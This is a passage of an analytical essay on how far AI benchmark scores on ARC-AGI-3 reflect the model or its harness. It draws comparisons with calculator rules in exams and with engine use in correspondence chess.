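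How much an aid raises a score also depends on the model's strength. Qwen was too weak to write useful tests, so requiring them lowered its score. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 without running code, so a simulator could add almost nothing. An aid can raise the score most for models that are good enough to use it but still fail many tasks without it.

Recent results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, show modest gaps between harnesses for strong models. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a difference close to the margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. These gaps are much smaller than the 17 points or more that separated Opus 4.6's nine harnesses on the previous version, but they compare only two harnesses per model. Opus 4.6 also scored only 4.9 points higher in Terminus 2 than in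 Claude Code on that version.

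## Where does the model end, and who earned the score?

A model deserves the credit for a simulator when it works out the rules of the game itself, but little when someone else supplies them. Most harnesses fall between these cases, because a developer provides a method and the model provides the rules. The boundary between model and harness also changes over time, because several techniques that began as software around a model are now part of how models reason.

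### ARC Prize's case against harnesses

ARC Prize keeps harnesses made for its benchmark off the official leaderboard. The argument for this rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is efficiency at learning new tasks.
2. A harness can carry its developer's knowledge of the task.
3. A score obtained with such a harness therefore credits the developer's work to the model.

The first premise comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, without the weights he gives to different tasks, his measure is:

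intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is higher when solving the task takes more than repeating what the system has already encountered.

Advice in a harness adds to the agent's priors. Suppose two agents learn the same game equally well, but one gets 100 units of information from playing, while the other gets 60 from its prompt and 40 from playing. By Chollet's measure they are equally intelligent, because each used 100 units in total. A score that counts only the information from playing makes the second agent look two and a half times as intelligent as the first.

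RHAE has this weakness because it counts moves in the game and doesn't account for what the agent knew beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* calls counting only moves, and not data, time, computing power or risk, an "opinionated decision". The rule against harnesses makes up for part of what the score leaves out.

ARC Prize wants to exclude two kinds of overfitting, meaning preparation that raises a score without raising the underlying ability. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for the exact games in the test. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for that type of game in general, for example by training on similar games or writing strategies into the harness. ARC Prize counts even a person's choice of tools as a possible source of overfitting.

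ARC Prize compares a model taking its official test to a person walking into the testing centre with no briefing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Chollet also argues that a general intelligence should solve the games without task-specific guidance, because ordinary people do.

### Is an interpreter like a wrench?

Some critics compare the rule to testing a mechanic without wrenches. Nobody can repair an engine with bare hands, so the test would reveal little about the mechanic. These critics consider tool use part of a model's ability and a Python interpreter standard equipment.

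The comparison works better for memory than for code. No model can play a long game without a harness that carries its history forward. But people can solve the games without writing programs, so a model that uses an interpreter is taking a somewhat different test.

OpenAI responded similarly to its own low score, arguing that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation. It also pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, had beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Codex is a general product, so this success is harder to attribute to a harness made for one test.

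Chollet accepted part of the reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that the provider offered to every API user and had not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

A plain Python interpreter seems to meet both of Chollet's conditions, yet ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default. The best reason for this default is another aim of its testing policy, to put people and AI through the same procedure. That is a reason to report scores obtained with an interpreter separately, but it does not show that the model's developer or anyone else solved the games for the model.

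### Whose knowledge is in the harness?

The second premise is true of some systems. In a 2020 contest on the original ARC puzzles, the winning program solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of operations that people had written in advance. Most of its knowledge about such puzzles came from those people.

A dispute on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out was less clear-cut. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a score of 36.08% on the public games for Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness built with the company's own software. The run cost $1,005 and completed 7 of the 25 games. Symbolica compared this score with the model's official 0.25%, which came from the semi-private games.

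In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv relayed the developers' statement that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Someone who had worked on early versions of the software responded that any harness has to explain how best to use its tools, and that this one gave the agent no solutions.

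These statements are compatible because a prompt can leave out the rules of every game and still tell the model what kind of games to expect and how to approach them. The human testers received no such advice. But the advice alone was not enough to solve the games, since Symbolica's agent scored 97.6% on cn04 and 0.22% on bp35.

The premise is less convincing when the model writes the simulator during play. Chollet's 2019 paper distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces to perform a task, and attributes the intelligence to the system. A simulator that the model writes from its own observations fits the description of a skill program well, so by Chollet's account it is evidence of the model's ability to learn.

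This defence covers only what the model wrote, and not any method or search tool that the developer supplied.

### Knowledge in the weights

A developer can also put knowledge of a benchmark into the model itself. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older grid puzzles, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

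According to the same document, a company could go further by having a model generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so that little in the test would be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it.

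The same doubt arose over Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

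Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on similar games, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the weak result could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

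Ning's evidence is too weak to show that Anthropic targeted the benchmark, but it does show why a minimal harness cannot guarantee a fair measure of learning. Chollet's formula counts knowledge of the games as a prior whether it is in a prompt or in the weights, and RHAE doesn't subtract it in either case. The official test prevents the harness from supplying this knowledge, but can't fully prevent a model from acquiring it in training.

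### Do hidden games make the rule unnecessary?

Another reply to ARC Prize is that nobody needs to ban overfitted harnesses, because they will fail on hidden games anyway. This is largely right about task-specific overfitting. A list of moves for one game is useless in another, and ARC Prize took steps to keep the games distinct. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

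Hidden games offer less protection against domain-specific overfitting. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a harness that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. The best commercial model without such a harness scored 37.6%. The result on hidden puzzles confirmed that Poetiq's system worked on puzzles its developers had not seen, but it doesn't separate Gemini's contribution from that of Poetiq's method.

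Few ARC-AGI-3 harnesses have been tested on the hidden games with a leading model. The Duke harness had mixed results on games its developers had not seen, which suggests that public scores aren't a reliable substitute for scores on the hidden games.

ARC Prize's conclusion therefore holds for some harnesses but not all. Whether it holds depends on how much the particular aid contributed to the score, which can differ even between two harnesses that both include a simulator.

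### Three tests of credit

The most direct test is **authorship**, meaning who wrote the aid and from what information. If the model wrote a rule after seeing it operate in the game, the model learned the rule, but if the rule was in the prompt, someone else did. This test requires the full record of a run, and even then it can miss that a model wrote something from memory. Breadth-first search is a textbook method, so a model that codes it during a game has probably recalled it from training.

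A **transfer** test checks whether the aid helps on tasks its author has not seen. An aid that works only on known games probably contains knowledge of them. The result depends on what counts as unseen. Advice about 64 by 64 grids may help on every hidden ARC-AGI-3 game but be useless for repairing software. Success on new games rules out memorised solutions, but the help could still be specific to that kind of game. This is less likely if the aid also works on other kinds of task.

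ARC Prize uses an indirect form of this test when it selects models. It evaluates commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with so many paying customers has to make its models useful for more than a benchmark.

One test is whether a weaker model gains as much from the aid. Even a weak model should benefit if the aid contains the answer, but if the aid only lets a model carry out its own ideas, a model with better ideas should gain more.

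A harness can also raise a weaker model's score a lot without giving away any rules. The Provider Adapter harness gave away none, but GPT-6 Astra gained 80.5 points from it at low reasoning effort and 35.9 at max. The harness removed a memory problem that hurt the low-effort runs more, and the stronger runs had less room to improve. So this test is weak evidence unless the authorship test supports the same conclusion.

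### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four aids.

| Aid | Who wrote it? | Does it transfer? | Does a weaker model gain as much? | Who earned the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank Python session | The model writes all the code | Yes, to many kinds of task | Probably not | Mostly the model |
| Template with a checker | The developer wrote the method, the model the rules | Across public games; no result on hidden ones | Possibly | Both |
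| Prompt with a game's rules | The developer | No | Yes | Mostly the developer |
| Copy of the real game | The benchmark's makers | No, each game needs its own copy | Yes | Neither |

A blank Python session contains no information about the game, so any rules in the code must come from the model. The nearest published case is the Strands Agents harness, which the company already offered for other work. Claude Opus 5 scored about 70 points more with that harness's general tools than on the official test.

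A weaker model gained much less from similar tools. Karten identifies the model in ARC Prize's OpenClaw test as Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 5 points above its official score of 0.18%. The two harnesses differ, and the official scores come from the semi-private games, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the benefit of general tools depends heavily on the model using them.

Real harnesses are rarely blank, though. Even a one-sentence instruction to write a simulator is a piece of strategy. Karten's Continual Harness started nearly blank, since it did not even explain which colours the map symbols stood for. But its developer had still decided that the agent should save routines and that a separate model call should revise them.

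Rodionov's May agent uses the template with a checker. In this harness, GPT-5.4 scored 41.29% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.12%, while both scored below 1% on the official test. The stronger model therefore gained more from the harness as a whole.

The answer is different for the template and checks alone, which Rodionov tested in a later ablation. With GPT-5.4, agents given these aids scored 9.0 points more on average than agents that kept textual notes. With GPT-5.5, they scored 4.5 points more. The gap between these gains could be due to chance, and GPT-5.5 had less room to improve. But it is also consistent with the template supplying some discipline that the weaker model lacked, in which case Rodionov deserves the credit for that part of the gain.

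A prompt that explains a particular game removes most of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. Bedi's experiment shows this most clearly. GPT-5.6, rather than a human developer, supplied Gemini 3.7 Flash with manuals of the rules. Gemini deserves credit for understanding the manuals and acting on them, but that is a different ability from working out the rules. Symbolica's prompt is a milder case because it gave advice on the type of game but not the solutions.

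An agent with a copy of the real game could find a winning route without understanding the game or using a language model. It could use the kind of program ARC Prize runs to check that players can't win too easily by chance, which explores a game's possible states and links them into a map. For the first level of LS20, ARC Prize's program calculated that a player moving at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning. Some early harnesses leaked access to copies or published solutions, and their developers have since closed the leaks they found.

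The copy also shows why the transfer test is not enough. If the hidden games had the same leak, the agent would do well on them too, and only the authorship test would reveal that the agent had not built its simulator.

### Techniques that moved into the model

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a person gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, began outside the model. Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the PaLM model's score on school mathematics problems from about 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, so by the weaker-model test, the technique mostly drew on an ability that large models already had.

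*ARC-AGI-3* traces how this technique moved from outside research on GPT-3 into OpenAI's internal projects Q* and Strawberry, and then into o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in steps without a special prompt. A tester would have counted those steps as part of the harness in 2022, but as part of the model in 2024. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to keep moving into models.

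In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialised model, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary school students. People had designed much of its strategy. The harness split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs the model had written, ranked them, and chose up to 50 to submit. The system scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field.

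OpenAI later ran its o3 model on the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions but without the hand-made strategy. It scored 395.64 points, above the gold medal threshold. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' answers, a check that the harness did not include.

o3 still relied on a harness. The model now decided how to check its work, but an interpreter ran its code, and OpenAI generated about a thousand solutions per problem and used a simple rule to choose which to submit. In 2025, OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose reasoning models in the next Olympiad. The company had not trained any of them specifically for the event, and their score would have placed sixth among the human contestants.

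### From single effects to equations

A similar change happened within ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. In the spring, models often picked up individual effects but missed the rule behind them. In ARC Prize's replays of the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container, dip it and copy the target pattern. GPT-5.5 often mistook new games for old ones, and played LS20 as if it were Breakout.

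In June, ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8 worked out the mirror rule in AR25 by the fifth frame. It inferred a reflection about column 31 after a blue object moved three cells left while an orange one moved three cells right. It finished the level in 24 actions, compared with 136 for Opus 4.7, which never stated the rule, according to the June account. ARC Prize's earlier analysis described Opus 4.7 as recognising the mirrored movement almost at once, so the two accounts may refer to different attempts.

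In July, Opus 5 wrote such relationships as equations, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize credited the model with strong logical reasoning and reported that it had beaten five public games that no earlier model had completed. MindStudio's *How Claude Opus 5 Cracked ARC-AGI-3 With Algebraic Reasoning*, a software company's blog post, relays an example in which the centre of one object is twice the axis minus the centre of another:

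x₄ = 2a − x₅

Here x₄ and x₅ are the positions of the two objects, and a is the position of the mirror line. The equation holds because the line lies halfway between the objects, so a = (x₄ + x₅)/2. With the line at column 31, an object at column 40 has its reflection at column 22. If the object moves three cells right to column 43, its reflection moves three cells left to column 19.

The equation predicts the result of a move before the model makes it, as a line in a simulator would. Opus 5 worked out the equation and its consequences in text, without running code.

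GPT-6 Astra went further in its notes. ARC Prize found that in s5i5 it listed operations with the coordinates of their controls, so "9−=(39,4)" recorded where to click to shorten one of the mechanisms. In wa30 it recorded the turn number, the player's position, which way the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything. A simulator stores this kind of information as its state.

In PRO-LONG, where Astra had an interpreter, it wrote similar knowledge as code, including programs for combat and for moving patrols in tu93. The same model can represent a game in shorthand or in Python, depending on what the harness allows. A rule that excludes only the Python version distinguishes between them by whether the model or the interpreter runs the simulation, although the model works out the game's rules in both.

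### Does it matter where the simulation runs?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined a person judging whether shapes on a screen would fit into sockets. The person could rotate the shapes mentally, press a button to rotate them on the screen, or use a brain implant that rotates them just as quickly. They argued that the three cases are alike in the respects that matter.

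Their parity principle generalises from this example. If we would readily call a process thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking even when it happens outside. Applied to ARC-AGI-3, the principle suggests that if Opus 5 is thinking when it predicts a reflection in text, an agent is also thinking when it runs a program to make the same prediction.

The main objection, from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that relying on a thing does not make it part of one's mind. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a calculation, but the pencil does no mathematics. Similarly, a Python interpreter runs a simulator whether its rules are right or wrong, and it plays no part in deciding which rules are true, however closely the model works with it.

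Benchmark scoring doesn't require philosophers to settle this question first. Even if the parity principle is correct, the interpreter is part of the thinking of the whole agent, which is the model together with its harness. The principle therefore supports crediting the agent for a simulation in Python, but it doesn't show that the trained network could have managed alone.

The principle also leaves open who deserves credit for the contents of an external aid. In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto, a man with memory loss, relies on a notebook. They suggested that the notebook counts as his memory partly because he had accepted its contents in the past, though they were unsure whether this condition was necessary. A copy of the real game could be as reliable and as easy to consult as Otto's notebook, but an agent that found one would have learned none of the rules.

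An interpreter runs a simulation exactly as programmed, while a model simulating it in text can make mistakes, as models did when they wrote out long Tower of Hanoi solutions. An interpreter can also run far more steps. If a model needed 50 tokens to write out each of the 2,496 positions in Schema's LS20 search, the search would take about 125,000 tokens.

*ARC-AGI-3* divides the ability it measures into exploring, modelling the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. A model that writes its own simulator has done the modelling, whether it uses equations or Python. If the harness then searches for the route, the harness has done much of the planning. Schema's runs on level 5 of LS20 suggest that this help can matter a lot, even when the model's program passes every replay check.

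## What do the rules on calculators in examinations show?

Exam boards decide whether to allow a calculator by asking which ability the exam should measure. A calculator removes a distraction if arithmetic is only a step towards the answer, but does the candidate's work if the exam tests arithmetic. Boards also distinguish between the calculator and anything a candidate has stored on it. Both distinctions apply to harnesses, but exam candidates can practise with a calculator beforehand, and it seems to change their scores much less than a harness can change a model's.

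### Relevant and irrelevant differences

American test designers work from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations published in 2014. Its first chapter, *Validity*, uses the term "construct" for the characteristic a test is designed to measure. A test that leaves out important parts of its construct underrepresents it. A test has construct-irrelevant variance if its scores also differ for reasons outside the construct, as when a mathematics test depends heavily on reading English.

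Suppose two pupils can both work out which calculation to do in each of 20 word problems, but one of them makes arithmetic slips in four. Without calculators they score 20 and 16, and with calculators they both score 20. Calculators remove an irrelevant four-mark gap if the test is meant to measure only how well pupils set up problems, but if it is also meant to measure arithmetic, they hide a difference in skill that the scores should reflect.

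A calculator can add irrelevant variance too, if only some candidates have one or some know theirs better.

England's formula sheets show that a change in what an exam is meant to measure can change which aids pupils get. The government decided that from 2022 to 2027, pupils taking GCSEs, the exams at about age 16, would not have to memorise the mathematics formulae. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then required exam boards to provide a formula sheet, according to its *Proposed changes to the assessment of mathematics, physics and combined science GCSEs*. Without the sheet, pupils would have lost marks for failing to recall something they no longer had to know.

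### Which calculators are allowed?

The main dispute over calculators concerns computer algebra systems (CAS), which manipulate symbols as well as numbers. A CAS can factor x² + 5x + 6 into (x + 2)(x + 3), for example, while an ordinary calculator can only evaluate the expression for a given x.

The SAT, a US college admission test, has a graphing calculator called Desmos built into its testing app. According to College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy*, candidates can use Desmos throughout the mathematics section or bring their own calculator, as long as it has no computer algebra system (CAS). College Board bans CAS from the SAT because it can interfere with measuring the abilities the test is designed to assess. It allows CAS on its Advanced Placement exams, where it says the same problem does not arise.

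The calculator maker Texas Instruments describes the SAT ban as a policy change that began in August 2025. College Board calls its guidelines a clarification, but acknowledges that it no longer allows some calculators it once permitted. Some candidates before that date therefore had an aid that later candidates could not use, although both groups received an SAT score.

The rival ACT also bans CAS. In its policy, updated in June, ACT (2026) adds that candidates can solve every problem without a calculator. ACT's *CAS Calculator FAQ* explains that CAS is banned because the test assesses whether students can analyse expressions and equations and know what to do with them. The FAQ calls using a CAS well a valuable skill, but one the test does not assess.

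AQA's *Specification at a glance* for GCSE mathematics lists three papers, each lasting 90 minutes and worth 80 marks. Calculators are allowed in the second and third papers but not the first, so every pupil has to work by hand for a third of the marks. Any topic can come up in any paper.

The difference between a pupil's marks on the first two papers is still a poor measure of how much the calculator helped, because the questions are different. Comparing a public ARC-AGI-3 score in one harness with a semi-private score in another has the same problem.

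In *Decisions on regulating use of calculators in new GCSEs* (2016), Ofqual let exam boards set different restrictions on calculators because it agreed with respondents that calculators affect validity more in some subjects than in others. It also wanted to leave room for new kinds of exam that make good use of technology. Under its current rules, in *GCSE (9 to 1) Qualification Level Conditions and Requirements* (2024), a board that allows calculators must publish its restrictions and keep the exam fit for purpose.

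### Stored programs

A permitted calculator can contain programs and notes that a candidate prepared at home. The boards treat these more strictly than the calculator itself, though they differ on what they allow.

| Test | Stored programs | Stored documents |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Remove any that do algebra, such as solving equations | Remove all |
| ACT | Remove any with CAS functions; others must be short and have a single purpose | Remove all |
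| GCSE and A level | Bring none | Clear the memory |

Examination rules differ on calculator programs that find numerical solutions to quadratic equations. ACT lists such a program as an example of what it permits. The SAT bans programs that solve equations, which appears to include this one, and UK candidates may not bring any prepared programs.

ACT argues for allowing such programs because the student still has to choose the right one, much as they would the right formula. Its FAQ limits a program to 25 logical lines in the calculator's own language. The program may not call another program, and the student may not compress code into data to avoid the line limit. These rules stop students from combining small permitted programs into a system that chooses the method for them. The June 2026 policy repeats the CAS ban without mentioning the limits.

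The UK rules come from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards. JCQ's *Information for candidates* (2026) tells candidates to clear the calculator's memory, switch on its exam mode and leave any operating instructions or prepared programs outside. JCQ's *Instructions for Conducting Examinations (ICE)*, the rules for schools in 2025–26, bar access to any information stored before the exam, including formulae and text, except scientific constants.

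The JCQ rule depends on when the information was stored. As worded, it doesn't stop a candidate from saving an intermediate result, or even a short program, during the exam.

### How much do calculators change scores?

Most of the research is about whether pupils learn better with calculators, not how much a calculator adds to their scores on the day of a test. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 reports containing 529 measured effects on achievement and attitudes, from kindergarten to the end of high school. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal in 1986.

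Using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's basic paper-and-pencil skills, both in exercises and problem solving. The exception was Grade 4, at about age nine, when sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, found that calculators helped with computation, especially when pupils could also use them in the test. It found little evidence that they improved pupils' understanding of concepts. In the typical study, one or more classes learned with calculators and a control group learned without them.

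Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found a similar pattern. Pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. Results were mixed when tests excluded calculators, but using calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills.

These reviews cannot show how much of a score comes from the calculator itself. If one class uses calculators both in lessons and in the test, and the other uses them in neither, the difference between their scores reflects both better learning and the calculator's help during the test.

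In 1995, Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell compared high school students' scores on SAT-type questions with and without calculators. Calculators raised scores modestly overall, but their effect on individual questions ranged from positive to negative.

A calculator can fail to help. Suppose a question asks for the last digit of 7²⁰. A typical calculator shows about 7.979 × 10¹⁶, which leaves out the last digit. A pupil who works out the first few powers sees that their last digits repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and since 20 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1. College Board tells SAT candidates that some questions are better done without the calculator.

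A calculator can therefore change which questions are hard, and so change the mix of abilities that the test measures. Simulators may have a similar effect in ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov's replay checks were associated with higher scores on some games and lower scores on others, though chance may explain much of this.

Bridgeman and colleagues found a modest overall gain from calculators, while changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by more than 35 percentage points. An exam board might reasonably treat the calculator as a minor condition of the test, but ARC Prize cannot treat the harness as one.

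### Does the aid help those who need it more?

Research on disability offers a way to check whether an aid removes an irrelevant barrier. The glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) distinguishes accommodations, which make a test more accessible without changing what the score means, from modifications, which change the score's meaning.

In an example from NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), a school has someone read a history exam aloud to a student with a visual impairment, and the score still reflects the student's knowledge of history. On a reading test, the same help would probably be a modification. The document also lists calculator access as a possible accommodation, but on an arithmetic test it would be a modification too.

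To test an accommodation, researchers give the exam with and without it to students who have the relevant disability and to students who do not. They then compare the gains:

differential boost = (gain of students with the disability) − (gain of other students)

Suppose extra time raises the average score of students with a reading disability from 50 to 62, and the average of other students from 70 to 73. The differential boost is the difference between the two gains, 12 minus 3, or 9 points. This suggests that the time limit held back the first group for a reason unrelated to the subject. If both groups had gained 12 points, the extra time might simply have made the exam easier.

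A stricter version of the test requires that other students gain nothing. In a 2005 review, Sireci, Scarpati and Li found that extra time often fails this version because it tends to help everyone. But students with disabilities generally gained more, which supports the weaker version. The reviewers also warned that accommodations, and the students who receive them, vary too much to support a general conclusion.

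Even the weaker version can mislead, because a differential boost may appear simply when the other students already score near the maximum.

It is hard to decide which AI models count as needing the aid. A weak model may gain more than a strong one because the aid removes an irrelevant barrier, or because it does the work the benchmark should measure. For example, Rodionov's template and replay checks helped GPT-5.4 more than GPT-5.5, but nothing shows that GPT-5.4 had a problem unrelated to learning the games. It may have been worse at learning them, in which case the aid did part of the learning for it.

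Disability researchers define the group by something the test is not meant to measure, such as poor sight. The equivalent for a model would be a known fault in how the harness presents the test. Lost memory is a clearer example than weak reasoning, because the Standard harness deletes a model's private reasoning whether or not the model can learn the game. Restoring that reasoning resembles an accommodation, as long as ARC Prize does not want to measure how well a model copes without it.

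### Calculators, stored programs and simulators

Most parts of a harness have a rough equivalent in an exam room.

| In an exam | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| A calculator with an empty memory | A blank Python session |
| A computer algebra system | A planner built into the harness |
| A stored program | A supplied template or checking program |
| Operating instructions | A prompt explaining how to use the tools |
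| A program written in the exam room | A simulator the model writes during play |

Like a calculator, a blank Python session carries out steps that its user has to choose. It is far more powerful, since the model can write a program in it that searches thousands of positions, but the model still has to decide what to search and how.

Schema's built-in search is closer to a computer algebra system (CAS), because it works out the sequence of moves for the model. ACT's reasoning would exclude this tool from a test of planning, but would not rule out using the same score as evidence that the model had worked out the rules.

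Supplied templates and replay programs resemble programs stored on a calculator, because a developer prepared them before the test. JCQ would bar all of them. ACT's approach is more useful here because it is based on how much choice the program leaves to the candidate. A replay check has a single purpose, as ACT requires. But the prompt in Rodionov's agents also includes an instruction to run the check after every change, so the developer has made part of the choice.

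A simulator written during play is like a program that a candidate writes in the exam room. It is allowed under a rule like JCQ's because nobody stored it beforehand. This supports crediting the model with the rules in the simulator, as the test of authorship does.

The comparison is weaker when the model remembers the program. A pupil who memorises a method and writes it down in the exam is doing what the exam rewards. But a model that had seen an ARC-AGI-3 game in training could write the whole simulator during the test without having learned anything from playing.

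The record of how a program developed can help settle such cases. *Validity* recommends studying how people reach their answers when the meaning of a score depends on their method. For a test of mathematical reasoning, this means checking whether they reason about the problem or follow a standard procedure that fits only those questions. Similarly, a simulator that starts with wrong rules and improves after each unexpected result is better evidence of learning than one that is complete before the first move.

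### Where the comparison fails

Exam candidates can get to know their calculator before the test. College Board advises them not to bring a new one, and offers practice with Desmos in the app they will use on test day. ACT's *Test Day Policies* points candidates to free video tutorials on both Desmos and handheld models. A candidate who prefers another approved calculator may bring it.

A model's familiarity with a harness depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps, so the Standard harness removes something they were trained to use. Giving every model the same harness is therefore less equal than giving every candidate Desmos. The Provider Adapter harness is more like letting candidates bring a familiar calculator, though some providers may have built better ones.

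It is uncertain how much familiarity matters. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simple harnesses, even though Anthropic and OpenAI make those products for their own models.

JCQ can ban operating instructions because candidates are expected to know already, from practice, how to use their calculators. A model given an unfamiliar tool has to learn about it from the prompt, and that explanation can easily include advice on how to play. Chollet and Symbolica's defenders disagreed on this point, and calculator rules do not resolve it.

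The idea of irrelevant variance is also easier to apply to large exams than to AI benchmarks. Thousands of candidates take the same exam, so researchers can study whether differences in arithmetic or eyesight affect the scores. A benchmark may test only a few dozen models, many of them related, and run each one once. With so little data, it is hard to distinguish an irrelevant advantage for one company's models from greater ability.

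An exam board can set a paper without calculators to see what candidates can do unaided. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 can't be tested this way, because it needs a harness to make even a second move.

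## What does chess with and without engines show?

Chess engines are programs that analyse a position and recommend moves, and the best are far stronger than any person. When players may use them, nearly every top-level game ends in a draw, so the result is little evidence of who is better. An aid can therefore hide the differences that a contest is meant to reveal. But players normally get their engines from someone else, while a model writes its own simulator, and this affects who deserves credit for the result.

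### Two sets of rules

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) governs over-the-board chess, in which the players meet in person. FIDE's *Article 11* bans players from using notes, taking advice or analyzing on a second board during a game. It also bans any electronic device the arbiter has not approved. A player found carrying one normally loses the game, and the arbiter may search players' clothes and bags.

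In games run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), players send their moves through a web server and usually have 50 days for every ten moves. The 2026 ICCF rules require players to decide their own moves but let them first consult engines, books, databases and endgame tablebases, which give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. Players in individual events may not consult another person. A clause added this year makes explicit that all rated events must allow computers.

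A FIDE rating measures what a player can do alone during a game, though it still reflects some help from engines because players train with them at home. The former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that people were starting to play more like computers. An ICCF rating measures the player, the engines, the hardware and the player's patience together. The rule that players decide their own moves hardly changes this, since a player can decide to copy the engine every time.

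FIDE uses the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, player A's expected score per game against player B is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76%.

### How often correspondence games end in draws

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 ICCF world championship finals. The table shows some of them.

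| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws, so the small fall in the draw rate after the 30th final does not mean that players had found new ways to win. The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games, drew 14 and took the title on a tie-break.

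A player's death seems to have decided the title in the 33rd final. A forum thread started by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, records 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died in December with ten of his 16 games unfinished, and the thread then records nine wins. The final ended with ten joint champions, probably the ten players who had not yet finished their games against Dronov.

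Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, writes that around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn. A stronger player who drew 98% of games and won the rest would score 51%. That is a lead of only seven Elo points, however much better the player understands chess.

Engines are not the only reason for the increase. The share of draws had already risen from 26% to 43% by the 10th final, before engines could have helped players of this standard much. Draws have also become more common over the board. In the 1886 world championship match, 75% of the games were decisive, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches (The Spectator Australia, 2022). Better players make fewer mistakes, with or without an engine. But engines are the most likely cause of the rise from 44% in the 14th final, which ended in 1999, to 93% in the 30th, because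 they overtook the best human players during that period.

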